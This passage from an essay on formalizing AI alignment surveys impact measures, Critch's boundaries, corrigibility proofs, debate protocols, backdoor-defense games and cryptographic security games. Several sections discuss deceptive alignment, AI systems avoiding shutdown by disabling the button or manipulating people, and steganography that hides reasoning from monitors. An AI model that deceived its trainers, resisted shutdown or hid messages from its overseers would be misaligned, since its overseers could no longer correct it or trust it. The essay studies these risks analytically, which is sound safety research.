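The action has changed the agent's ability to achieve this goal, however trivial the difference between the two states. Only an action with exactly the same result as doing nothing leaves every goal unaffected, and an agent limited to such actions could never do its task.

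Designers must therefore choose which goals to protect and how much weight to give each one. Random goals may work well in a grid world because many of them depend on whether the agent can still move the crate. In a larger world, an effect that people care about might change only one random goal in a million, and a sample of 30 goals would miss it 99.997 percent of the time. AUP also measures what the agent can achieve, which may not change if the agent persuades someone to hand over their savings.

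Designers could instead try to agree with the system on every goal that matters. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, calculates a minimum cost for such agreement. For N people and AI systems to agree on M objectives to within an error of ε, they must in the worst case exchange a number of bits that grows at least in proportion to

M · N² · log(1/ε).

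This holds even if everyone is perfectly rational and has unlimited computing power. Each objective adds modest overhead, but the number of objectives, M, could be enormous. If the world has 100 relevant yes-or-no facts and there is a separate objective for each combination, M is 2¹⁰⁰. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and recommends agreement on a small set. AUP avoids this overhead by using random goals, which nobody has to agree on, but a random sample may leave out what people value.

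### Boundaries as zero information flow

A definition can also forbid influence across a particular boundary. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, wants AI systems to respect the boundaries of living things, such as cell membranes, fences and national borders. He hopes that very different parties could agree on this norm, because one can define a boundary using mutual information and causation, without referring to anyone's preferences.

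He divides the state of the whole world at time t into four parts. For a person, they would be roughly as follows:

- the viscera Vₜ, the inside of the system, such as the person's thoughts and organs;
- the active boundary Aₜ, which the inside mainly controls, such as speech and movement;
- the passive boundary Pₜ, which the outside mainly controls, such as what the eyes and ears receive;
- the environment Eₜ, which is everything else.

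The definition uses conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z). This is the information that Y gives about X to someone who already knows Z. Critch defines infiltration, the flow of information inward past the boundary, as

I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ),

averaged over time or taken at its maximum. Exfiltration is the corresponding outward flow,

I(Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁ ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ).

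If infiltration is zero, the environment affects what a person thinks and does next only through what the person perceives. If exfiltration is zero, the person affects the world only through actions, so nobody can read the person's mind directly. Critch calls a boundary "perfect" if it has both properties, and expects real boundaries to be approximate.

Suppose a fraudster tosses a coin to decide whether a victim should make a payment. If an implant in the victim's arm presses the payment button, someone who knows everything about the victim's mind and senses still can't predict the payment, but the coin reveals it, so infiltration is 1 bit. If the fraudster instead sends a fake message from the bank, and the victim does whatever the screen says, the coin adds nothing to the prediction once an observer knows what is on the screen, so infiltration is 0. In both cases the coin determines the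 payment, and the mutual information between coin and payment is 1 bit.

The definition avoids the main weakness of the radio engineers' analysis because its four parts cover the entire world, so nobody can overlook a channel. But it places no limit on the channel it permits. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a summary of Critch's idea, defines a boundary violation as infiltration. A commenter on that summary raised this problem, writing that it doesn't help very much to know that an attacker can take control of you only through your normal inputs. The commenter's practical remedy was to live inside a computation that receives no input, but this would be of little use, like an AI with no impact.

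Some acceptable events count as infiltration. Critch imagines two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. He says this crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it, as long as Bailey's "decision rule" keeps operating and leads Bailey to open up. A decision rule describes how the system turns its present state and perceptions into its next state and actions, and a living system must act so that its rule remains a good description. This condition would help identify a murder as a violation, because murder ends the victim's decision-making, but not the fraud, because the victim reads the message, decides to pay and goes on making decisions afterward.

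Infiltration also depends on which histories of the world are possible and how likely they are. If the implant is in place but the fraudster never uses it, infiltration is zero. Zero mutual information under a single prior is similarly inconclusive. Requiring zero mutual information under every prior would correspond to requiring zero infiltration in every environment the person might face, including some that would overwhelm anybody's defenses.

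Other objections concern where the boundary lies. Scott Garrabrant, whose theory of agents resembles Critch's, praised the post but doubted that every part of a boundary is either an action or a perception. He thought some parts might be controlled by both the inside and the outside, or by neither. Another commenter pointed out that an unborn child has no separate boundary at first and acquires one over many years.

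### Recent definitions of corrigibility

Corrigibility may not require a complete account of harm, since an AI system that lets people correct it gives them a chance to fix what its designers left out. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) proves that one agent design is corrigible in a broad range of model universes. The agent always picks, from its best actions, one that leaves its reward function unchanged, if one exists. The proof also requires the universe to satisfy a condition about preserving that function.

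Nayebi has since published a companion paper on corrigibility. It gives an agent five separate scores and ranks them instead of adding them up:

1. deferring to people;
2. keeping the off-switch usable;
3. telling the truth;
4. having a low impact;
5. doing the task.

The agent may never give up any of a higher-ranked score to improve a lower-ranked one. Nayebi proves that the best policy under this ranking is corrigible in a game where the person and the AI each see only part of the situation, even when the game lasts many steps. Nayebi calls this the first general guarantee over several steps, although the 2019 paper had already proved corrigibility for its own class of universes.

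The low-impact score checks whether an action is reversible, compared with doing nothing, and uses auxiliary goals as AUP does. When someone asked whether "don't kill all the humans" should be part of the core, Nayebi replied that it could be one of those auxiliary goals. Adding it would fix this omission, but a proof about the five scores can't show that they cover everything that matters.

Byrnes doubts that this work can succeed. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he points out that an AI can avoid shutdown by disabling the button or by talking people out of pressing it. A definition of corrigibility must forbid both, so it has to distinguish manipulation from good advice. Measures of impact can't do this, because manipulation and good advice both change what people want. Max Harms has proposed a stopgap that penalizes any difference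 between a person's values and what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. This applies the on/off comparison to one mind, and it can't distinguish manipulation from good advice either. Harms says that it would discourage an AI from talking about the history of philosophy, and Byrnes adds that even plain facts can change what a person wants.

An AI might give people information without trying to influence what they end up wanting. Byrnes finds this attractive but thinks such an AI would be useless for the work he considers most important, explaining unfamiliar truths about AI safety. To explain something difficult, the AI has to care whether the listener understands it, and people's beliefs are entangled with their desires.

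Byrnes suspects that the problem is the concept of manipulation itself. People call something manipulation when they trace a person's action back to someone else's free will instead of the person's own, and they imagine free will as uncaused. An AI that understood people well would see that all their desires have earlier causes, so the distinction might not constrain it. He guesses that manipulation, empowerment and corrigibility have no true names, or at least none that would help with alignment.

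Wentworth argued in reply that corrigibility does have one. A general intelligence probably solves problems by dividing them into smaller ones and giving each to a part of itself. If one part could take over the others for its own purposes, the intelligence would rarely finish anything complicated. Any working mind must therefore have some way to stop its parts from manipulating each other, and Wentworth guesses that different minds would arrive at the same one.

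Byrnes answered that human brains don't have such separate parts. Someone drying a sweater before a party still has the party in mind, so they don't ruin the sweater in a hot dryer. Wentworth objected that people do get absorbed in a subgoal and forget what it was for. Byrnes agreed, but said that people notice afterward and learn from it. He saw no lesson for AI in this beyond the usual plan, in which the system keeps its supervisor's wishes in mind. Wentworth called his own argument "frustratingly non-constructive", because it suggests that a definition exists without giving any part of it.

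## Security games for AI systems and the missing winning condition

In the indistinguishability game for encryption, anyone who saw the challenger's coin flip can tell whether the adversary won. Several research groups have tried to define safety properties of AI systems as similar games. Their games differ in who the adversary is and what it may do, and most of all in how to tell whether it has won.

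### Debate as an interactive proof

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems on tasks too long or too difficult for people to check directly. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a person decides between them. The idea comes from interactive proofs, in which a verifier with little computing power questions a powerful prover it has no reason to trust. An interactive proof must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince the verifier of a false one, except with a small probability. Like a security definition, soundness covers every dishonest strategy.

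The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a fast verifier can use an interactive proof with a single prover to check any computation that fits in a moderate amount of memory, even if it would take exponentially long to run. But the theorem's proof needs every step of the computation in mathematical form, and the theorem can fail if some steps consult a black box. Human judgment is a black box in this sense, because nobody has written down the exact procedure for deciding, for example, whether a contract clause is fair.

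Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, showed that a second prover solves this problem. They model human judgment as an oracle, which answers questions but doesn't reveal how it reached the answers. A fixed procedure M, such as a set of instructions for reviewing a contract, consults the oracle many times and ends with "yes" or "no". Debater A claims that the answer is "yes", and debater B disputes it. The verifier V may put only a few questions to the oracle. A debate protocol has completeness c and soundness s, with c > 1/2 > s, if:

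- whenever the correct answer is "yes", V accepts with probability at least c when A is honest, whatever B does;
- whenever the correct answer is "no", V accepts with probability at most s when B is honest, whatever A does.

The adversary is therefore the dishonest debater, whichever side it is on. It may send any messages and has unlimited computing time. The honest debater must run in not much more time than M takes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the protocol doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the verifier.

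In their simplest protocol, A writes out every step of the computation, B names one step as a mistake, and V checks only that step. If A is honest, every step is correct and B's accusation fails. If A's conclusion is false, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest B can point to it. So c = 1 and s = 0, and V needs only a constant number of human judgments, however long the contract is. For this to work, V must be able to look up selected parts of what A wrote. If V can't, A can state what the computation looked like halfway through, and B can choose which half to dispute. They repeat this until a single step remains, which takes about 20 rounds for a million steps.

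People don't always give the same answer twice, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider an oracle whose answers are random. In their example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn, and the instructions exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. A leaves out one study and estimates that 3/4 of raters would call it flawed. If B objects, human raters examine the study. A wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 3/4, and otherwise B wins.

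This protocol has completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5. Repeating it 101 times and taking the majority result makes the right outcome about 98 percent likely. But the number of human judgments grows with K², where K measures how strongly the final answer depends on small changes in the oracle's probabilities. Suppose a reviewer approves a contract only after approving each of its 100 passages. If the chance of approving a good passage falls from 1 to 0.99, the chance of approving the whole contract falls from 1 to 0.37. A change of 0.01 leads to a change of 0.63, so K is at least 63, and the debate would need far more human judgments than reading the entire contract. Even for K = 1, the published protocol has the verifier draw about 20 million samples of the disputed judgment.

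### Who is honest, and who is right

The guarantee always assumes that one debater follows the honest strategy. In the encryption game, the challenger is honest because it represents the people who use the cipher. In a debate, the honest player is another AI system, and the definition doesn't cover two debaters who both deceive the verifier. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would train the two systems against each other in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other. After training, no person judges the debates, and users trust A's answer unless B objects.

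Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, find the assumption that one debater is truthful particularly worrying and doubt that the two systems would have equal abilities. They returned to a single prover, although other researchers had already proved that this can't work for every computation that consults an oracle. For example, if one bad passage is enough to reject the contract, a dishonest prover needs to lie about only one of the 100 answers, and a verifier without an opposing debater to point out the lie has to check nearly all of them.

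Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Suppose a review uses 10,000 judgments and ε is 1 percent. A prover who wants to change the result must falsify more than 100 answers, and a verifier who checks 500 answers at random has less than a 1 percent chance of missing all of them. The verifier also has to confirm that the prover asked the oracle the right questions, which is harder when later questions depend on earlier answers. Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural requirement for human judgment. People make mistakes, so a conclusion that a few mistakes could overturn deserves little trust.

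Robustness also addresses part of a problem that Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open. Random answers can represent a judge who is inconsistent, but not one who is consistently wrong. If the result is robust, consistent errors on a few questions do no harm, but errors on many questions still do. Suppose a contract contains a clause that shifts all liability to the customer, and raters regularly overlook it because its wording sounds harmless. The "correct" answer in a debate is whatever M outputs given the raters' judgments, so the contract passes. Under the definition, a debater who defends this contract is honest, and the outcome is not a successful attack.

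### Arguments with errors that nobody can find

Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that a person with enough time could check every step of the argument. A capable AI system may reach correct conclusions that it can't justify in this way. If debaters instead break a claim into smaller claims and argue about one of those, a dishonest debater can give an argument that contains an error neither side can find. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem.

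The standard example is a debate over whether a number is prime. The number 8,051 is 83 × 97, but a dishonest debater could claim that it is prime and split the claim into nine smaller ones: no number from 2 to 9 divides it, no number from 10 to 19 does, and so on up to 89. (Any composite number has a factor no larger than its square root, here about 89.7.) Eight of these claims are true, and the honest debater can quickly find the false one. For a 600-digit number, a fast test can still show that it isn't prime, but finding the false claim would mean finding a factor, which may be infeasible. The honest debater then knows that the argument is wrong somewhere but has to guess where, and it loses if it disputes a true claim.

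*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the three researchers who devised doubly-efficient debate, replaces the second debater with an estimator. The prover still splits the claim into smaller ones, but the estimator assigns each a probability instead of searching for the false one. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 claims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator can say that each is 99.9 percent likely to be true. These estimates don't commit the estimator to accepting the overall claim, and the prover can't gain by disputing any of them because it doesn't know which claim is false. The protocol thus relies on the prover's computing power being limited too, and it uses the same notion of computational indistinguishability as the encryption game.

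*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary for other alignment researchers, describes the result as a protocol that rewards honesty at equilibrium, even if the two systems have similar computing power. At an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. This guarantee differs from the earlier one, in which an honest debater does well against every possible opponent. The equilibrium guarantee supports a conclusion about a trained system only if training brings both systems close to an equilibrium.

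The result also relies on a stability assumption, which roughly means that an argument's conclusion shouldn't depend on tiny changes in the estimated probabilities. According to Brown-Cohen and Irving, the protocol needs this assumption to be useful but not to be safe. Without it, an honest prover may fail to establish a true claim (a failure of completeness, in the language of interactive proofs), but the protocol still discourages dishonesty (soundness).

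One way to make an argument stable is to support each claim with several independent pieces of evidence and go by the majority. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post by someone who doesn't work on debate and hadn't had the analysis checked, examines what happens if the evidence isn't independent. Eleven independent witnesses who are each right 80 percent of the time have a correct majority about 99 percent of the time. If all eleven repeat the same newspaper report, the majority is right only 80 percent of the time. The protocol's inventors acknowledge that nobody can verify independence by consulting the oracles and list this as an open problem.

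### Detecting a backdoor

A backdoor is a change to an AI model that makes it behave differently on particular inputs, called triggers, and normally everywhere else. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, wrote the defense against backdoors as a game. Others had already shown that a defender who sees only the model may be unable to tell whether it contains a backdoor. In this game, the defender therefore also sees a particular input and has to decide whether it is the trigger. The players use functions from an agreed class F, each of which returns 0 or 1:

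1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a probability distribution D over inputs and a function f from F.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger x\*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from F. It must differ from f on x\*, but may differ from f with probability at most ε on an input drawn from D.
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input or f\* with x\*. The defender sees the function's complete description and says which case it is.

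The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single detection method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

The attacker doesn't choose the trigger x\* and must commit to f before seeing it. This order matters, as the class of functions that return 1 for exactly one string of n bits and 0 for all others shows. If the attacker could see x\* first, it could let f return 1 only for x\* and f\* return 1 only for some other random string. The two functions would differ on just two inputs, one of which is x\*. The attacker would have removed an existing backdoor instead of inserting one, so nothing about f\* would look unusual. In both cases the defender would receive much the same thing, a function with a random special string and an unrelated random input, and no method could do noticeably better than guessing at random.

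Detection is easy when the moves happen in the proper order. The attacker fixes f before learning x\*, so x\* is almost certainly not f's special string. Since f\* must differ from f on x\*, it has to return 1 there. The defender only needs to check whether the function returns 1 on the given input, which would almost never happen by chance.

The main theorem uses the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of functions is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, consider the rules that return 1 for all numbers above some threshold. They can label any single number as 0 or 1, but can't label 3 as 1 and 5 as 0, so their VC dimension is 1. Christiano and colleagues proved the following:

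| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Defender with unlimited time | The best possible confidence is 1 minus a constant multiple of ε times the VC dimension, but never less than 1/2 |
| Efficient defender, efficiently learnable class | The class is efficiently defendable |
| Efficient defender, class that isn't efficiently learnable | Defense is still possible for some classes, at least if programs can consult a random function |
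| Efficient defender, all circuits of polynomial size | Defense is impossible if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscators exist |
| Small decision trees, uniformly random inputs | Defense takes about as long as evaluating one tree |

"Learnable" here means that an algorithm can use random examples of a function's behavior to produce, with high probability, a rule that is nearly always right. A defender who can reconstruct the normal function this way can compare its output with the suspicious function's. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, the constants in the proof guarantee that a defender with unlimited computation wins about 98.5 percent of the time. The result on circuits limits this approach. It assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and indistinguishability obfuscators exist, and the construction by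 Jain, Lin and Sahai gives good reason to expect that the obfuscators do. So for functions complex enough to hide their workings, efficient defense probably fails even though unlimited defense succeeds.

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves cooperatively when it detects signs of training and uncooperatively when it doesn't. In the analogy, D is the training distribution, f is a fully cooperative model, f\* is the deceptive one, and x\* is an input on which it misbehaves. They explain that the analogy is imperfect because the attacker in the game has to cope with a random trigger, whereas a deceptive model's bad behavior need not occur on random inputs. That behavior comes from the model's design and the training data, which makes defenses based on learning less convincing, since a similar learning process produced the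 deceptive model.

They are more hopeful about defenses that examine how a function computes its answer. Their defense for decision trees, for example, checks whether the input leads to an unusually deep branch. In deceptive alignment, developers would also have the training data and a record of the training process, neither of which the defender in the game receives. This information might make up for obfuscation.

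The game has an exact winning condition because the coin flip determines the defender's correct answer. Judging the backdoor requires checking only whether f\*(x\*) differs from f(x\*), not whether the backdoored behavior is harmful. A company that trained a clean model and fears that someone has tampered with it has such an f, but developers who worry about deceptive alignment don't, because f would be the fully cooperative model they are trying to build. The analogy treats f as given, even though f has to capture everything people mean by "cooperative".

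*Information Theory and Cryptography*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes among its open problems developing better formal notions of defendability and finding a natural class of functions that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. Christiano and colleagues also regard the second as a central challenge. The agenda also covers steganography, in which a model hides information in ordinary-looking text. Monitoring a model's written reasoning is of little use if the model can do this, so the institute wants theoretical bounds on how much a model could hide and on how well countermeasures such as paraphrasing work. These problems concern what an observer can detect, which cryptographers already know how to define.

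### A game for helpful and harmless output

In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) try to define a single game that covers every way an adversary could make an AI system fail. Their model of an AI system has a learning phase, which turns data into a model, and an inference phase, which turns a prompt and some context into a result. The context might include the developer's instructions or a web page the system has retrieved.

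Villa and colleagues judge whether a result is acceptable with a predicate, φ(prompt, context, result), which returns only true or false. It is true if the result is correct, useful and harmless. A result can be correct but useless. In their example, a user wants to know when the next meeting is, and the answer is "It is the one which follows your current meeting."

They first define how well the system works when nobody interferes with it:

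1. The system learns from its normal data.
2. An efficient algorithm that hasn't seen the trained model chooses a prompt and a context.
3. The system produces a result.
4. The game returns 1 if φ is true for the prompt, the context and the result.

The system is p-complete if the game returns 1 with probability at least p for every such algorithm.

The security game replaces this algorithm with an adversary, who chooses the prompt. Depending on the threat model, the adversary may also be able to see the model, change the training data, supply the context, or query the model before the final attempt. The adversary wins if φ is false for the final result. A second predicate, ψ, excludes trivial wins. For example, an adversary who controls all the training data could teach the system that elephants can fly and then get it to repeat this, which wouldn't show a weakness in the system.

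The system makes mistakes even without an adversary, so Villa and colleagues count only the additional failures:

Adv = Pr[the adversary wins] − (1 − p).

Suppose a system has completeness 0.95, and an adversary makes it produce an unacceptable result with probability 0.20. The system would fail with probability 0.05 without the adversary, so the adversary's advantage is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. The system is ε-secure against adversaries with the stated powers if no efficient one has an advantage greater than ε.

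In the encryption game, the baseline is always 1/2 because the rules include a fair coin. Here the baseline depends on the system, so comparing systems by advantage can be misleading. A system with completeness 0.50 that fails 60 percent of the time under attack gives its adversary an advantage of only 0.10. Judged by advantage alone, it is more secure than the system in the previous example, although it fails three times as often under attack.

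The definitions allow some real proofs. Suppose one system proposes answers and another filters them, and each is responsible for part of the predicate, so that φ is true only if both φ₁ and φ₂ are. If the two systems have completeness p₁ and p₂, the combination has completeness

p ≥ p₁ + p₂ − 1,

because it can fail only when at least one of them does. With 0.97 and 0.98, this gives at least 0.95. The same reasoning applies to attacks. If adversaries can beat one part with probability at most 0.08 and the other with probability at most 0.07, they can beat the combination with probability at most 0.15.

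Villa and colleagues also prove that a strong form of confidentiality conflicts with completeness. Take a system that learns to tell cats from dogs from n labeled pictures. Suppose that nobody who examines the trained model can tell whether one particular picture had the right label or the wrong one, except with an advantage of at most ε. Now swap the labels one at a time, as in the hybrid argument for encryption. After n swaps, the system has learned to call every cat a dog, but each swap can have changed its behavior only slightly. If the learning algorithm treats the two names alike, its accuracy is therefore at most

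1/2 + nε.

With 10,000 pictures and ε = 0.000001, the bound is 51 percent. Villa and colleagues conclude that this kind of confidentiality makes the system useless, but their conclusion depends on the size of ε. With ε = 0.0001, the bound is 150 percent, so it rules nothing out.

### How anyone would know who won

The proof about cats and dogs can rely on agreement about which pictures show cats. Villa and colleagues state that the predicate φ is "not implementable" for a general assistant, and that no algorithm can define correctness or usefulness for one. They add that different companies, governments and users may want different predicates. A developer who wants the system to promote censorship could choose a φ that counts censored answers as successes.

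| Game | The adversary wins if | How anyone can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | it guesses which message the challenger encrypted | compare the guess with the coin |
| Backdoor defense | the defender mistakes one case for the other | compare the answer with the coin |
| Debate | the verifier reaches the wrong conclusion | carry out the whole procedure, with a human judgment at every step that needs one |
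| Villa and colleagues' game | the result is not correct, useful and harmless | evaluate φ, which nobody can implement |

A security definition can be workable even if it involves a predicate that no program can compute. Semantic security covers uncomputable functions of the message, but in the equivalent indistinguishability game, the adversary only has to guess a bit that the challenger chose at random. Nobody has found a similar replacement for φ. In Villa and colleagues' game, the challenger must evaluate φ to announce the result. A random bit can't replace that evaluation, because whether an answer is harmless doesn't depend on a choice the challenger made.

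The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes the same difficulty with debate in *Theory and AI Alignment*. OpenAI recruited him in 2022, when its alignment researchers hoped that theorems such as IP = PSPACE might show how a weak verifier could force a powerful AI system to tell the truth. But all these theorems apply only to statements that have been expressed mathematically. Aaronson wonders whether formalizing "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" might be 90 percent of the problem. He still hopes that the approach will prove useful.

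Shafi Goldwasser, who defined semantic security with Micali, said in Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) that she didn't know what aligning AI with human values means, because those values "seem to be a moving target". If she is right, even a perfect formula for φ could become outdated, and a proof that relied on it would then guarantee something people no longer wanted. Secrecy doesn't have this problem, because whether an eavesdropper can read a message doesn't depend on whether people still care about keeping it secret.

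In practice, researchers would replace φ with human raters or another AI model. Suppose they run 1,000 attacks and the raters object to 200 of the results, so the adversary seems to succeed with probability 0.20. If the raters miss half of the unacceptable results, the true probability is 0.40, and the advantage is 0.35 instead of 0.15 (assuming the estimate of completeness is right). An adversary who knows how the raters decide can look for results they will miss. The raters' verdict is then a proxy under optimization pressure, which is the problem the definition was supposed to solve.

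### Can the predicate stay open?

Someone could reply that a definition is useful even if nobody has filled in the predicate. Cryptographers also use definitions with parts left open. In Canetti's framework, designers describe a different ideal process for each task, and his theorem about combining protocols holds for all of them. Villa and colleagues' bound for two combined systems holds whatever φ₁ and φ₂ are. That bound could help a designer decide whether to build one large system or two smaller ones, without settling any question about human values.

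The predicate can also be narrow. For example, a company might require that an AI assistant never send email to an address outside the company. A program can check this from the list of sent messages, so the company can play the game, count the adversary's wins and calculate a meaningful advantage. Many practical security requirements for AI systems are like this, and Villa and colleagues' definitions can be applied to them without a theory of human values.

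The reply is much weaker when the predicate φ is supposed to mean "correct, useful and harmless". If φ is true for every result, every system has completeness 1 and no adversary ever wins, so every system is perfectly secure. The definition can't exclude this choice of φ. Lipton could prove that his colleague's formula was empty because the formula was definite, but no one can examine φ in that way until it is specified.

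Designers cannot avoid choosing a predicate by demanding security under every predicate, because an assistant has to give some answer, even if it is a refusal, and for any answer there is a predicate that rejects it. Semantic security, by contrast, can protect every function of the message because a cipher that reveals nothing protects them all. Reductions don't help either. Villa and colleagues' theorem reduces the security of a combined system to that of its parts, but nothing yet connects the parts to a precisely stated hard problem, such as recognizing quadratic residues.

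A designer could try to approximate the full predicate by combining many narrow ones. In general, the combined system's completeness is at least 1 minus the sum of the parts' failure probabilities. If 50 systems each enforce one rule and fail 1 percent of the time, this lower bound is 0.50, though the true value may be higher. Better components would raise the bound, but the rules would still cover only the harms that someone had thought of. An adversary who found another harm could cause it without winning the game.

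## Whether alignment has an adversary

A cipher's designer plans for the worst attacker because real attackers look for whatever the designer missed. An AI system needn't be an attacker at all, since its developers are trying to build something that helps them. Anyone who wants cryptographic standards for alignment therefore has to explain why a system that nobody meant as an enemy should meet definitions made for enemies. The reasons that Wentworth and others give for seeking true names amount to an argument like this:

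1. A capable AI system searches hard through its options for those that score well on some criterion.
2. A hard search finds the gaps between the criterion and what people intended, as an adversary would.
3. Therefore, a criterion is safe only if its definition holds against every adversary.

*AI safety mindset*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, explains the resemblance between alignment and cryptography by comparing what designers have to show. A bridge engineer has to find one design that stays up, whereas a cryptographer has to find one that withstands every possible attack. Such a design is harder to find, and it is also harder to confirm because the failure of all attacks so far doesn't show that the next one will fail. Choosing a criterion for a powerful search is similar, because anyone who expects the criterion to produce a certain result is claiming that every other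 possible result scores lower.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested at a conference that an AI with the goal of improving the compression of its sensory data would be motivated to do science and create art. Discovering a pattern does make data easier to compress, but the AI could do much better by building a device that encrypts a stream of zeros and later reveals the key. A billion encrypted zeros look random and take up a billion bits, but once the AI has the key, a short program can reproduce them all. This option defeats Schmidhuber's criterion without anyone being hostile to him, because it scores higher than science and art.

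### Values that steer a search

Alex Turner, who helped devise attainable utility preservation, accepts that a search aimed at almost any criterion would defeat it. He is about 95 percent confident that nobody will train an evaluator that can withstand an equally intelligent system trying to score highly. But he denies that an agent has to aim its search at its own values.

He imagines a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school. She could make him care about how she would rate his work and behavior, or make him care about working hard and behaving well. At first, both versions of the boy act alike. As the boy who cares about ratings gets cleverer, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and gives higher marks to plans that involve spending time near the teacher. Much later, he works out that writing certain symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees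 would make his model of her judgment return a score of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The boy who cares about hard work has no reason to look for such a plan, because it involves no hard work.

For Turner, a value is a collection of influences on decisions. Someone who values candy might have a few thousand small rules, such as:

- on seeing candy, grab it;
- when hungry and low on sugar, if the current plan could lead to candy, make that a goal;
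- on hearing the word "candy" when hungry, salivate.

A person would still value candy if they lost the rule about salivating, or if a rule responded to "sweets" instead or applied at a slightly lower level of hunger. Replacing candy with flowers in every rule would destroy the value, but many smaller changes wouldn't. Turner concludes that values don't need to be perfect. He also thinks it makes no literal sense to maximize a value, because the rules don't assign a score to anything. Someone who searched for whatever activated the rules most strongly would probably find a strange input that exploits them rather than a life with lots of candy.

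He expects an agent that can think about its own thinking to avoid such inputs. For example, an AI that values diamonds could predict that simulating a malicious superintelligence might trick it into a bad plan that produces few diamonds, so it would spend its time on better ways to make them.

How much an agent overrates its chosen plan depends on how many plans it considers and how large the errors in its scores can be. Suppose all plans are equally good and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of three plans is overrated by 0.85 on average, and the best of a million by 4.9, a modest increase for so much more searching. The damage comes from rare plans with enormous errors, like the one with the blackboard, and a handful of ordinary plans is unlikely to include one.

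Steven Byrnes, who doubts that corrigibility has a true name, replied that an evaluator can tolerate small errors too. If it compares each plan with a billion stored patterns, losing a few of them hardly changes the scores. He also argued that Turner's account leaves out the programmer. Suppose a programmer wants diamonds and trains an AI whose concept of a diamond is slightly different. The AI finds a clever way to make huge numbers of things that fit its own concept. It rates this plan as excellent, though the programmer would say it exploits a loophole. The AI's care not to fool itself doesn't help, because it uses its own concept to judge whether it has been fooled.

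Turner discusses two people who are obsessed with diamonds but differ slightly in their values, since one prefers pink stones and the other white. He expects both would still make diamonds if they became superintelligent. That is probably right, but a customer who wanted pink diamonds might get none from the person who prefers white. By Wentworth's 2ε bound, a difference between two people's values is harmless if they nearly agree about every option within reach. The candy example makes this plausible for ordinary life, where people mostly encounter ordinary candy, but a very capable agent could reach options that nobody has encountered before.

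After talking to Byrnes, Turner attributed their apparent disagreement to his unclear writing. He explained that he objects to agents that pursue mainly or only the evaluator's output. Someone who thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun isn't such an agent. So whether a capable system aims its search at a criterion depends on how people build it. Turner proposes rewarding a pretrained model whenever it collects diamonds, in the hope that it comes to value them, but he admits that this leaves questions open. Nobody can yet predict which kind of agent such training would produce.

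### Whether anything is thinking back

Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, objects to comparing a hard search to an adversary. Computer security deals with intelligent opponents who look for flaws in a defense. Pope thinks research on giving AI systems good values usually has no such opponent, because the mathematical laws that govern training are not "thinking back". He grants that a misaligned AI would think back, and that people would then need to reason like security engineers. But he sees preventing misalignment as a research problem on which there has already been enormous progress, mostly through large pretrained models. He cites experiments in which the language model RoBERTa, with little pretraining, learned shortcuts that happened to fit a small set of examples. With more pretraining, it generalized from the same kind of examples according to grammar.

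A critic agreed with Pope that training itself does not oppose the developers, but pointed out that it searches possible programs for one that does well on a given loss function (the formula that scores errors) and dataset. If that program is intelligent, it may become an opponent. The critic believes that most choices of loss function and data would miss the narrow range that leads to a well-meaning AI, so developers need the habits of security engineers before training begins. Pope seems to think the range is wider, and therefore that training is less likely to create an opponent.

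The critic also asked whether alignment methods that work on today's systems will keep working once a system thinks about those methods. Progress on shortcuts in grammar leaves this question open, because RoBERTa wasn't reasoning about its training.

A commenter on Arbital's article distinguished between developers who optimize for X and are unhappy when they get it, as Schmidhuber would have been, and developers who optimize for X but get a system that pursues a different goal, Y. The commenter expected most serious people to accept that the second case could happen, but not that it resembles a security problem. The reply was that an advanced system pursuing Y might deliberately pose as one pursuing X. Developers who had fixed every difference they knew of would then be in the same position as a cryptographer whose cipher has survived every attack so far. This is a good reason to treat such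 a system as an adversary, but only if it can hide its goal and has a motive to do so.

Without that motive, a search usually does less damage than an enemy. Suppose a criterion gives these scores to three options:

| Option | Score | True value to people |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 |
| B | 10 | 8 |
| C | 5 | −100 |

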